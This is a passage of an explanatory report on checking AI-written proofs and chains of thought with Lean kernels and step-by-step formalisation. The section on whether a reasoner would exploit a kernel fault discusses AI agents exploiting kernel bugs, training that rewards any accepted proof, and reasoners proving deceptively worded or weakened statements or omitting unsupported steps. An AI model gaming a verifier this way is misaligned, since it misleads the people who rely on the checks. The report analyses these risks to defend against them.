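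This protection does not make checking slower. On Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. De Moura also expected a proof of lean4lean's correctness within a few months. Such a proof would be valuable because lean4lean follows the official kernel's code closely. In December, Breitner mentioned rumours that an AI had finished the hardest part of the proof, but nobody had published it yet.

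### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The new kernels soon had a serious test. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines, too long for anyone to read before deciding whether to believe it.

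Sutherland (2026) used Claude Code to run the first day's checks and logged them in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Nanoda accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads. The newest version of con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 files, although five initially hit its step limit. The official kernel had also accepted every file, but its slower run on the exported proof was still going that evening.

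The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it used a kind of data type they didn't yet support. This is how a sound but incomplete checker should behave.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. By then con-ron had checked it too, along with the official kernel and several checkers from third parties. The statement works through four tests that Xena had proposed on 12 November for AI-written Lean:

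1. The formal statement must be the right one. Mathlib already contained a short definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had examined before this proof existed.
2. The code must compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code must prove that statement and not a similar one. Comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche each confirmed the match.
4. The proof must be valid, which was the kernels' job.

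The kernels checked an exported file that contains the proof but no runnable programs. This would stop an attack like the one Hulin found, which needs a malicious program alongside the kernel, but not the Collatz trick, which still works after export. To guard against the Collatz trick, the communities relied on several up-to-date kernels, two of which had proofs of soundness.

The exported proof fills 61.6 gigabytes, and con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory to check it, so Paulson's complaint about the burden of stored proofs still applies. Few proofs are checked this thoroughly. Around 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code, and Xena noted in November that nobody had yet run the four tests on them systematically.

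### Would a reasoner exploit a kernel fault?

An AI agent told to produce a hard proof might find it easier to exploit a bug in the kernel. Breitner set out to build a verified checker partly because of this worry, but in December described it as theoretical. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked, only publicity stunts made to look as if one had.

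Breitner is well placed to hear of such cases, but an exploit that nobody noticed would go unreported. An OpenAI agent turned one reported fault into two working exploits, so ability is no longer much of an obstacle. Whether training encourages a reasoner to try matters more. If developers reward it whenever Lean accepts a proof, getting a single false proof accepted would make similar attempts more likely.

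A reasoner is unlikely to have that first success by accident. The faults that Selsam and Kumar found need input that ordinary Lean source code doesn't produce, so the reasoner would have to write programs that pass input directly to the kernel. A developer who wants to check single steps from a chain of thought doesn't need such programs and can refuse any submission that contains one. De Moura is right that soundness can't rest on a filter like this, but it takes almost no effort as an extra precaution, and it makes an attack on the kernel unlikely for short steps about invoices or algebra.

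Anyone who keeps an exported proof can also detect an exploit later, because a corrected kernel will reject a proof that depended on the fault. Rechecking won't catch a reasoner that proves a true statement worded so that the reader mistakes it for a different one, because every future kernel will accept that proof too.

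## How far automatic formalisation has come

Con-leche could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about three minutes because the proof was already in Lean. Chains of thought are in English, so they have to be translated before a kernel can check them. Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary-language statements or proofs into a formal language. It improved greatly in 2026, when language models formalised some of the longest proofs in mathematics. But most of the measured progress is on tasks that differ from a step checker's.

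### Translating statements, finding proofs and translating proofs

Statement translation turns an English claim into a formal one. Proof search starts from a formal statement and looks for any proof the kernel will accept. Proof translation turns a written proof into a formal proof that makes the same argument.

Argument (a) about the £8,500 invoice shows why the difference matters. It wrongly put the total at £9,850 and concluded that one signature was enough. If a program translates only the conclusion and searches for a proof, the search fails without showing where the argument went wrong. If the program translated the whole argument, Lean would reject the line with the false total.

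*PROOFBRIDGE* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier systems handled only statement translation or only proof search. For example, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people had translated the problems by hand. Newer benchmarks test several kinds of work. *Live lean triathlon* gives AI agents a bare formal statement, a list of formal intermediate results, or an outline of the proof in English.

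To certify a conclusion, a program needs to translate the final claim and its premises, then search for a proof. A step checker needs to translate the proof itself. It can translate each step as a separate statement, then search for a short proof of that step from the earlier ones it relies on. Most steps make only a small advance, so these searches should usually be easy, and translation is the harder part.

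### From competition problems to research theorems

In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Yuhuai Wu and colleagues gave general-purpose models a few examples of translated statements. The models then perfectly translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems into Isabelle.

By 2025, developers were training models specifically for this task. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model whose first attempt matched a human-written Lean statement for 40.5% of the problems in one collection and 26.7% in another. These scores are not directly comparable with the 2022 result because the problems, the formal language and the scoring all differed.

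In one of their examples, a customer needs at least 550 doughnuts, which come in dozens at $7.49 a dozen. The cheapest order is 46 dozen, for $344.54. A version of Claude 4 used a rounding function that doesn't exist in Lean, so its translation did not compile. The translation by Kimina-Autoformalizer, a specialised model, set the price at $7.49 per doughnut. The cheapest order would then be 552 doughnuts for $4,134.48, but the translation still gave the answer as $344.54. It also omitted a type declaration, so it did not compile either. Adding the declaration would have made it compile, but the price would still have been wrong.

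Wu and colleagues also tried generating 16 translations with Kimina-Autoformalizer and choosing one from the largest group of equivalent versions. This raised the model's score from 35.1% to 45.9% on one collection, but only from 2.6% to 3.0% on a set of combinatorics problems. This kind of voting can remove occasional errors, but it can't help much when a model rarely translates a problem correctly.

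In 2026, researchers moved on to research-level mathematics and to agents that use Lean's error messages to revise their work. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 771 theorems with written proofs but no public Lean version. A theorem counted as correctly formalised if at least one of four attempts preserved its meaning. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored 41.9% alone and 79.8% with AIProver as a tool. OpenAI's Codex rose from 34.1% to 62.4%.

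### How researchers score a translation

The easiest test to run is whether the code compiles. This catches nonexistent functions and missing types, but Lean compiles any well-formed statement, including a false or irrelevant one. Jana and colleagues cite results from ShadowBench, a set of 178 research-level examples, on which the best agent's statements compiled 61.8% of the time but had the right meaning only 11.2% of the time. If every correct translation compiled, fewer than one in five of the compiled statements were correct.

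Some earlier studies compared a translation's wording with a human-written reference, a method that Jana and colleagues call unreliable in their ProofBridge paper. "Total > 10000" and "total ≥ 10000" are almost identical as text but give different answers for an invoice of exactly £10,000.

A better test is whether Lean can prove the translation from the reference and the reference from the translation. The proof search has to be limited, because any two true statements imply each other. A powerful enough prover could show that 2 + 2 = 4 implies Fermat's Last Theorem by proving the theorem from scratch. Wu and colleagues therefore allow only one simple search command and require each proof to use the other statement. As a result, the test probably rejects some correct translations whose equivalence takes longer to prove. The reference can also be wrong, and a new chain of thought has no reference.

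A language model can judge a translation without a reference by comparing it with the English. But a reader who relies on that judgement adds a learned verifier to the trusted base, with the weaknesses such verifiers show when grading proofs. The AIProver paper by Jana and colleagues adds that model judges can give different verdicts on the same input and are slow when a training run needs many verdicts.

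Human review remains the usual standard for checking formalisations. For the benchmark in *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) had a model draft each Lean statement and correct it until it compiled. A different model and a human expert then compared the statement with the original problem, and a second expert gave final approval. They used Lean to test whether the code compiled because models were often good at explaining what the code meant but bad at predicting whether Lean would accept it. This procedure is practical for the benchmark's 298 statements but far too slow for checking every step a chatbot writes.

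None of these methods tests whether a formal proof makes the same argument as the written one. Jana and colleagues call this proof faithfulness and know of no reliable check for it. Existing checks depend on model judges, so they mainly score AIProver on the meaning of the theorem. A system could score well on that while replacing every step of the written proof.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

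Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1995, Andrew Wiles published the first proof, which was 129 pages long. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents turned a simplified version of the proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes. Mathematicians had expected the work to take years.

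Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a proof written entirely by AI agents. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally suggested priorities. The agents divided the problem into smaller theorems on a shared platform, and the finished proof uses 29,511 of them. Before anyone worked on a new statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. They caught several false statements, but on the last day one agent approved a false lemma, and another then found a counterexample.

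Such mistakes slowed the work but could not make the final theorem false, because a sound kernel won't accept a proof of a false lemma. The platform had compiled each proof separately, so Anthropic rebuilt them all as a single Lean project. The build confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and derived Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version. Readers therefore only have to understand a short statement about powers of whole numbers, and don't have to trust the agents' definitions.

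It is harder to say how closely the Lean proof follows the written one. It keeps Wiles's outline but proves several famous intermediate theorems only in the special cases it needs. After the agents had finished one part, a human reviewer's remark led an agent to reread the statements and work out which of Barry Mazur's arguments the agents had used. According to the project's documentation, nobody has refereed the code as mathematics.

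### The classification of finite simple groups

In October 2026, the AI company Axiom announced a Lean version of the proof classifying the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. The Lean version has about 43.1 million lines, and Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce it (*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026).

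The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, along with many small ones such as misprints. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification needs. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report an issue in a published argument for the theorem and say that their proof uses a different argument. Axiom disclosed this change, which means that the Lean proof certifies the classification but not that published argument.

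### What to ask about AI-written Lean code

On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of many separate results rather than one enormous proof. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and organised the papers into 372 groups. OpenAI promised to add Lean versions of more of the proofs.

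The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who runs Xena, proposed the four tests that Lean users later applied to the Riemann proof. One of them, compiling the code, mostly requires a large enough computer. Buzzard does it in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete files. Judging whether the formal statement is the right one requires someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

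Buzzard gives an example of a plausible but wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem. With different letters, it is:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : Nat, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the code, because the code only defines the statement without proving it. The correct version must also require x, y and z to be positive.

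People would soon notice this mistake, because every attempt to prove the statement would fail. A translation that is too weak can go unnoticed. If the translator remembered to exclude 0 but also required n to be a multiple of 4, the statement would be true and much easier to prove. Fermat had an argument for that case. Every kernel would accept a proof of it, even if the file still had the name of the full theorem.

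Some of the code in OpenAI's release proves less than the accompanying paper. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered everything, and Buzzard suspects that some formalisations were unfinished when released. But a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume, wrongly, that the code proved its main theorem.

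A formal statement can be hard to check even when it states the right theorem. Anyone verifying what Axiom proved has to read around 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't yet have. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom had managed to prove it.

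That evidence rules out some mistakes better than others. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But a definition loose enough to cover extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove. To help rule this out, someone could try to prove that Axiom's definitions match independent constructions of the groups. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves how many elements each has, but the 15 do not include the largest, the Monster.

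### Missing definitions and computing costs

A translator can't formalise a claim about an object that has no formal definition. Yuan and colleagues had to postpone 23 of their 321 undergraduate and graduate problems because of gaps in Mathlib. Some problems in Riemannian geometry, which studies curved spaces, needed definitions and standard results that the library lacked. In a more extreme case described by Buzzard, just stating the Hodge conjecture formally took more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

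Benchmarks can hide this difficulty. A public leaderboard from Lean favours problems that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of extra material. Axiom's prover ranks first, with 264 solved problems. The leaderboard measures proof search well, but the agents start from statements that somebody else has written and reviewed.

AI is also filling the gaps. In November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) announced a formal version of a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. The formal version has about 16 million lines, and other projects can import its definitions. Buzzard trusts Mathlib because experts have carefully checked it, but nobody can read 16 million lines as fast as agents write them. Wider coverage makes it possible to state more claims, but people then have more definitions to review.

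Computing costs are falling but still matter. The Fermat project used about six billion output tokens (fragments of text written by a model), or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. Compiling the result takes nearly six hours on a machine as large as the one Anthropic lent to Buzzard. Much of the code is repeated, since about two in five theorem statements in the proof files also appear word for word in another file. The proof also needs maintenance. About a quarter of the proof files had to change when the team moved to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib.

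Individuals can already complete smaller projects. Anthropic reports that researchers using three personal Claude subscriptions formalised Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days.

### From research theorems to ordinary steps

Finding proofs is unlikely to be the main obstacle to checking ordinary reasoning steps, because agents that can formalise the classification of finite simple groups can also prove simple arithmetic, such as that £8,500 plus 20% is £10,200.

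In a chain of thought, every step that the conclusion depends on has to keep its meaning in translation, whereas the Fermat project had one final statement that had to be right, and its agents could correct or discard any of the others. If a translator gets 95% of steps right, a 20-step chain will contain one mistranslated step on average. A mistranslation that makes a true step false, as Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem does, causes a false alarm, while one that weakens a false step until it becomes true lets the error past the verifier.

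Training can make this worse because most developers reward a translator when Lean accepts its output, so a correct proof of the wrong theorem gets the same reward as a proof of the right one. AIProver's training gives a complete proof only 0.30 points if the statement has the wrong meaning, and more than 0.90 if it has the right one. This improvement mainly helps preserve the theorem's meaning. Training a step checker also requires rewarding the translator for translating a false step as a false statement, even though Lean will then reject it.

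Outside mathematics, Mathlib usually has no equivalent. Experts had already agreed on a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, but no standard library defines an invoice, a new supplier or the need for a second signature. A firm could write definitions and rules for its own invoices, have someone check them once, and use them for every later invoice. This could work well for a narrow, repetitive task. A general-purpose chatbot would need new definitions for many of its questions, and the reader would have to review them or trust the model that wrote them.

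The cost would also have to fall for everyday use. On research-level theorems, AIProver costs $0.32 per attempt on its own and $1.55 with Claude Code. At the lower price, 20 attempts would cost $6.40, which is reasonable for an important proof but not for a routine invoice. Simple steps should cost much less. Prospects are currently best in school and undergraduate mathematics, where Mathlib already has most of the definitions and a step is often a single short claim.

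## Checking a mathematical chain of thought one formalised step at a time

A checker can formalise and prove an argument one step at a time instead of all at once. Several research groups have built such checkers since 2024. The checkers divide up the work in similar ways but differ in how they treat a step they can't prove, which largely determines how much an acceptance can be trusted.

### The procedure

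A step checker works in five stages:

1. Split the text into steps.
2. Record which assumptions and earlier steps each step uses.
3. Write each step in a formal language as "these assumptions entail this conclusion".
4. Search for a proof.
5. Have the kernel check the proof.

In the correct argument about the £8,500 invoice, for example, the step that gives the total uses the price and the £1,700 tax from the step before. In Lean it could look like this:

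```
theorem total_step (price tax total : Nat)
    (given : price = 8500)
    (earlier : tax = 1700)
    (meaning : total = price + tax) :
    total = 10200 := by omega
```

The search command `omega` handles whole-number arithmetic. The theorem takes the tax as an assumption because the checker proves that step separately. The translator also had to add the assumption that the total is the price plus the tax, which isn't written in the argument.

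Nobody has to trust the proof search, but there is more risk in splitting the chain of thought into steps, recording their dependencies and translating them into formal statements. Language models usually do this work, and a kernel can't detect their mistakes, so all three stages belong to the trusted base even though the models are unreliable. For example, if the splitter drops a sentence, no later stage will check it.

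Simple programs can catch some of these mistakes by checking that the pieces together make up the original text, that each step cites only earlier ones (so the argument isn't circular), and that the steps lead to the conclusion the reader asked about. The last check is necessary because Lean can accept individual commands in a proof that never reaches its goal, as *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) explains.

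The record of dependencies affects what a proof shows. Suppose a text derives *b* from *a*, and then *c* from *b*. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FaithSieve* that a proof of *c* directly from *a* confirms neither of the written steps. A strong prover is more likely to produce such a proof, because it can skip a bad step that would have stopped a weaker prover.

### Safe's four outcomes

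Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, applied this procedure to solutions from several language models. One model splits each solution into steps, with instructions not to change anything, even a mistake. GPT-4o translates the steps into Lean statements, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which has 7 billion parameters, makes up to 16 attempts to prove each one. In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the step gives its original price as $36. The Lean statement is that if the sale price is $14.40 and is 0.4 times the original price, then the original price is $36.

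Each step ends with one of four outcomes:

- it needs no check, for example because it only repeats something;
- the system could not formalise it;
- the system formalised it and proved it; or
- the system formalised it but could not prove it.

When GPT-4o marks a step as "needs no check", it is acting as a learned verifier and accepting the step. It may skip a step that it classes as simple and intuitive, although its instructions require it to formalise every numerical operation.

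To see how common the outcomes are, Liu and colleagues ran the system on solutions that Llama 3.1 had written to 500 competition problems.

| Outcome | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formalised and proved | 25,017 | 57.3% |
| Formalised but not proved | 5,792 | 13.3% |
| Not formalised, or no check needed | 12,843 | 29.4% |

The paper reports that 72.2% of steps were formalised, but its counts give 70.6%. The remaining steps include both those that Safe tried and failed to formalise and those that needed no check. The paper doesn't count these separately, so the share that Safe failed to formalise could be as high as 29.4%.

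The 30,809 formal statements make up a dataset called FormalStep, which other researchers can use to test provers on single steps. The prover succeeded on 82.1% of the number theory statements and 72.3% of the geometry ones. Even a perfect prover might not reach 100%, because nobody has shown that all the statements are true.

A proof can fail even when the step is correct, because the translator may have turned the step into an unprovable statement or the prover may have run out of attempts. In the Llama 3.1 solutions, 56.7% of proved steps belonged to solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps that Safe formalised but could not prove. The proof outcomes are informative, but too noisy for Liu and colleagues to reject every solution with an unproved step.

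### From outcomes to a score

Instead, they trained a small LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time, to turn the outcomes into a score between 0 and 1. Its input is a list such as "proved, proved, not proved, no check needed", without the text or mathematics. They trained it on solutions labelled by whether the final answer was right, and found that about 2,000 solutions to 500 problems were generally enough.

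Safe then takes a weighted product of this score and the score from a process reward model, so a low score from either lowers the result. When a reasoner writes five solutions to a problem, Safe picks the one with the highest combined score.

Liu and colleagues tested this on grade-school problems from GSM8K, competition problems from MATH-500 and university problems from CollegeMath. They compared Safe with majority voting and with four learned verifiers of similar size to the prover. Two of these verifiers were process reward models, and the other two score whole answers. The percentages of correct answers on MATH-500 were as follows.

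| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 49.1 | 26.1 | 76.9 | 40.8 |
| Majority vote of five | 50.5 | 24.8 | 78.9 | 39.3 |
| Lean outcomes only | 55.1 | 33.0 | 78.9 | 48.2 |
| Best learned verifier | 58.1 | 34.7 | 79.8 | 49.7 |
| Best pair of learned verifiers | 59.6 | 35.6 | 79.8 | 50.1 |
| Safe | 60.0 | 36.3 | 80.4 | 52.4 |
| At least one of five correct | 70.8 | 48.9 | 87.8 | 62.6 |

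Across the three datasets, Safe beat every verifier used alone in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and reasoner. But Safe combines two scores, so it is fairer to compare it with a pair of learned verifiers. Its lead over the best pair averages one percentage point, and most of that comes from DeepSeekMath. The Lean outcomes alone do impressively well, given how little information the network receives.

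Safe's final score, however accurate, is no longer a result checked by a kernel. A solution with unproved steps can be selected, and if all five solutions are wrong, one of them is still selected. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the link between Lean's output and the score is fairly indirect. A reader could still inspect the separate Lean proofs, each of which has the usual guarantee for its own formal statement.

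Liu and colleagues suggest that Safe could also provide rewards for training. Training would then optimise the reasoner for scores from the network and the process reward model, neither of which is sound. If the network had learned to give higher scores to long runs of proved steps, for example, a reasoner could raise its score by adding easy sums unrelated to the problem.

Another obstacle to using Safe in training is the number of model queries it needs. The prover averaged seven attempts per step, and Liu and colleagues estimate that checking a step takes four to eight times as many queries as scoring it with a process reward model. Lowering the limit from 16 attempts to eight cut the average to 2.67, and the prover still succeeded on more than 80% of the statements. The models they used are now old, so a current prover would probably prove more of the true statements.

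### Whole solutions, sentences and dependency graphs

An earlier system, described in *Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024), was stricter about failures. It sampled 64 solutions to each problem and translated the question and each proposed answer into an Isabelle statement. It then turned each solution into a formal outline, had an automatic prover fill in the details, and rejected the outline as soon as one step failed. But a solution needed only one success in ten formalisation attempts, so a bad solution had ten chances to pass because of a mistranslation. The system chose the most common answer among the verified solutions.

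With Google's Minerva 62B as the reasoner, this raised accuracy on GSM8K to 71.4%, compared with 67.2% for an ordinary majority vote. Accuracy reached 79.4% when GPT-3.5 wrote the formal statements.

Some of the benefit came from certifying answers without checking the written arguments. When Zhou and colleagues left out the translated solutions, so that the prover had to prove each answer directly, accuracy on number theory fell from 31.9% to 29.2%, still well above the 23.7% for a majority vote. On algebra, where the full system was only one point better than a majority vote, leaving out the solutions removed the gain. If the system couldn't verify any solution, it used a majority vote of all 64 solutions, so a reader who saw only the answer couldn't tell whether Isabelle had checked anything.

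*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) translates one sentence at a time into Isabelle and proves it before moving on. If a sentence fails, the system retries only that sentence and keeps everything it has already proved. The user can also put an unproved sentence on hold, and the proof then continues as if that sentence were true. Proved sentences appear in green and those on hold in yellow.

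They tested it on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, which are correct, so every failure was a false alarm. With Llama 3 8B as the translator, only 6.1% of solutions passed completely on the first attempt, compared with 5.3% when the model translated each solution all at once. Allowing ten attempts raised the figure to 27.9%, but no sentence passed in about half the solutions. The translator was small, and larger models would do much better. But some sentences can't pass with any translator because they make no claim, such as "Make sure you see why this is the case." When Hu and colleagues removed such sentences from 100 number theory solutions and put the rest in logical order, the share that passed completely rose from 6% to 12%.

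StepProof lets the proof of each sentence use everything before it. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) criticises this because the prover can take shortcuts that are not in the written argument. In one example, the text derives its third step from the second, but a prover that could use everything before that step derived it from the first, making the second redundant.

Putting a false step on hold can also undermine the checks on later steps. Suppose an argument wrongly gives the invoice total as £9,850, and the user puts that step on hold. Later steps can then use the false total along with the original price and tax rate. The total contradicts the price and tax rate, so the prover could prove every remaining step, including false ones.

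ProofFlow has a language model draw a graph of the dependencies between steps, then turns each step into a separate Lean theorem that can assume only what the graph allows. Cabral and colleagues tested it on 184 undergraduate-level proofs. A step scored zero if its Lean version failed to compile with its proof or used the wrong dependencies. Otherwise, it was scored from 0 to 1 on how well it preserved the original step's meaning. ProofFlow averaged 0.545, compared with 0.123 for translating whole proofs and 0.072 for translating steps without a graph. The scoring favours ProofFlow because it counts the dependencies as correct whenever the system enforces its graph, even though a model drew that graph. Still, restricting each step's assumptions prevents the shortcuts, and a false total can no longer contradict a price that the later steps aren't allowed to use.

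### Changing the checker or the author of the formal steps

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) keeps the formal steps but replaces the kernel with a language model. Its system, MATH-VF, writes each step as a conclusion with the premises it needs, rarely more than four. The language model then judges whether the conclusion follows, using the algebra program SymPy and the solver Z3 for help.

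This tolerates small gaps that would stop a proof assistant. In their tests, fewer than 10% of correct solutions passed when a model translated them for Coq, another proof assistant. On ProcessBench, the benchmark for finding the first mistake in a solution, MATH-VF averaged 74.1 and a 72-billion-parameter process reward model averaged 78.3, but MATH-VF's scores fell less as the problems got harder.

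But the paper's worked example shows what the system loses without a kernel. It defines f as 3ˣx² − 3ˣy − 3ˣ + x² − y − 1, and the step to check is that if f is negative, then x² < y. The transcript factorises f as (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y + 1), although the last sign should be a minus. Z3 correctly confirms that x² < y whenever x² − y + 1 is negative, and the model accepts the step. But the step is false, because when x and y are both 1, f is −4 and x² equals y. Nothing had checked that the formula given to Z3 matched the original step. A proof in Lean would have had to justify the factorisation too.

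The reasoner can also write the formal steps itself. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to add a short record to each step. The record contains the step's number, the steps it depends on, the logical rule it uses and a formal conclusion. An automatic prover then tests each record. The model gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right and every step passes, and 0.3 if its answer is right but some step fails.

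They compared this with rewarding right answers alone on a set of hard logic puzzles. Both methods produced right answers more than 91% of the time. But according to a model judge, only 22.0% of the answer-only model's responses combined a right answer with sound reasoning, compared with 76.1% after training on the steps. The puzzles' premises were already in formal language, which removed much of the translation problem. Chen and colleagues also warn that the records may not cover everything in the prose, so a chain can pass with a gap in it. The reasoner chooses what goes in the records, and a dishonest one could leave out a step it can't support.

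In ProofSketcher, by Kommuru and colleagues, the model writes a sketch in which each part has a label such as "rewrite", "induction" or "split into cases". The kernel, rather than the model, then uses fixed rules to determine what has to be proved. If the sketch splits into cases according to whether a condition holds, the kernel requires a proof for both, so the model can't omit a difficult case. When a proof fails, the kernel reports which part failed and why, such as a missing lemma, and the model revises only that part.

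The paper reports that ProofSketcher proved 92.2% of the theorems in miniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, and 44.6% of those in ProofNet, a university-level set. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 88.9% and 37.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper describes a kernel for a simple logic without explaining how it handles benchmarks written in Lean's much richer logic. ProofSketcher also starts from a theorem that is already formal and checks a sketch written for the kernel. Protecting someone who reads an English chain of thought would still require a faithful translation between the English and the sketch.

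### What to do with unresolved steps

Suppose a chain's conclusion depends on all 12 of its steps, and the kernel has accepted proofs of nine. Assume for now that the translations are faithful and the stated premises are true. What should a checker do about the remaining three steps?

The checker can first try to prove that an unresolved step is false, as ProofFlow does. If the step gives the invoice total as £9,850, Lean can prove that the stated price and tax give a different total. The checker can then reject the step for a definite reason. If neither the step nor its negation has a proof, the checker needs a rule for how to treat the step.

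**Rejecting the chain** keeps the full guarantee, because a chain passes only if the kernel has accepted every step. But many sound chains fail. If a prover proves 81.2% of sound steps, the overall rate on FormalStep, and failures are independent, a sound 12-step chain passes with probability 0.812¹², or about 8%. (The prover's real rate on sound steps was probably higher, since some FormalStep statements may be false.) For 90% of such chains to pass, the prover would have to prove about 99.1% of sound steps.

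**The checker can accept the steps as assumptions**, as StepProof does with its hold button. The kernel then guarantees only that the conclusion is true if the three unresolved steps are true. This can be useful if the checker shows those steps to the reader, who then has three steps to examine instead of 12.

If the checker hides unresolved steps, most of the protection disappears, because a sound kernel leaves every false step among them. Suppose 5 out of 100 steps are false, and the prover proves 80% of the true ones. That leaves five false steps and 19 true ones unresolved, so about 21% of unresolved steps are false. If a chain has three unresolved steps, the chance that at least one of them is false is about 50%, even though the kernel has approved the other three-quarters of the chain.

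**A learned verifier can judge the steps.** Suppose it catches 90% of false steps, wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and its errors are independent. The table compares the three rules for a chain with three unresolved steps. It also includes the case where the same verifier judges all 12 steps without a kernel.

| Rule | Sound chain passes | Chain with one false step passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0% | 0% |
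| Accept | 100% | 100% |
| Learned verifier for three steps | 86% | 9% |
| Learned verifier for all 12 steps | 54% | 6% |

The kernel greatly reduces false alarms, but it doesn't help catch the false step. That step has no proof, so it always reaches the verifier, which still misses it 10% of the time. The kernel even makes the flawed chain slightly more likely to pass, because the verifier has fewer sound steps to flag by mistake.

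Because the verifier has fewer steps to judge, it raises fewer false alarms, so a developer can make it stricter. With three steps to judge, it could wrongly flag 18.5% of sound steps and still pass 54% of sound chains, the same share as before. A stricter verifier should catch more false steps, but a reasoner trained to pass this combined checker could still exploit whatever the verifier misses.

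FaithSieve, the system by Wang and colleagues, is a recent example of a mixed approach. It marks each claim it examines as passed, refuted or inconclusive, and uses a Lean result only if a model judges the translation faithful. With GPT-5.4, it correctly identified the first mistake, or the absence of one, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad-style proofs, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4 alone. To save money, however, FaithSieve sends only a few suspicious steps for detailed checking. If the model finds nothing suspicious about a false step, Lean may never check it, so FaithSieve doesn't satisfy premise 1, that the checker has examined every step.

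The record of premises and conclusions can also help a learned verifier. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, rewrite a proof as short blocks of English, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and have a language model check each block separately. On Hard2Verify's competition proofs, this method found about 90% of the incorrect steps, roughly as many as when the model judged the original proof, and raised fewer false alarms. In research papers with known errors, it also found more of them. A step checker could pass its unresolved steps to the verifier in this form, so that each step comes with the premises it is supposed to follow from.

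The best rule depends on what the reader will do with the result. A manager who wants to approve routine invoices automatically should reject any chain with an unresolved step and send it to a person. A mathematician reading a long proof would probably prefer to see the three unresolved steps, with a learned verifier's comments on each.

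## When the formal statement is not what the step said

A checker's approval of a step means little unless the formal statement means the same as the written step. This is premise 2, and step checkers usually rely on a language model to satisfy it. In 2026, researchers measured how often the translation from written step to formal statement goes wrong.

### Three ways to mistranslate a step

Cornish and colleagues built FaithformBench for this purpose. They distinguish three ways in which a translator that produces well-formed Lean can still fail, shown here with the £8,500 invoice, which comes to £10,200 with 20% tax:

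- Error induction turns a valid step into a false statement. "The total is £10,200" becomes `8500 + 8500 * (20 / 100) = 10200`, which is false in whole numbers because Lean rounds 20/100 down to 0.
- Silent correction turns an invalid step into a true statement. "The total is £9,850" becomes `8500 + 8500 * 20 / 100 = 10200`.
- Semantic drift changes the meaning without making a true step false or a false step true. "£10,200 exceeds £10,000" becomes `10200 > 9000`.

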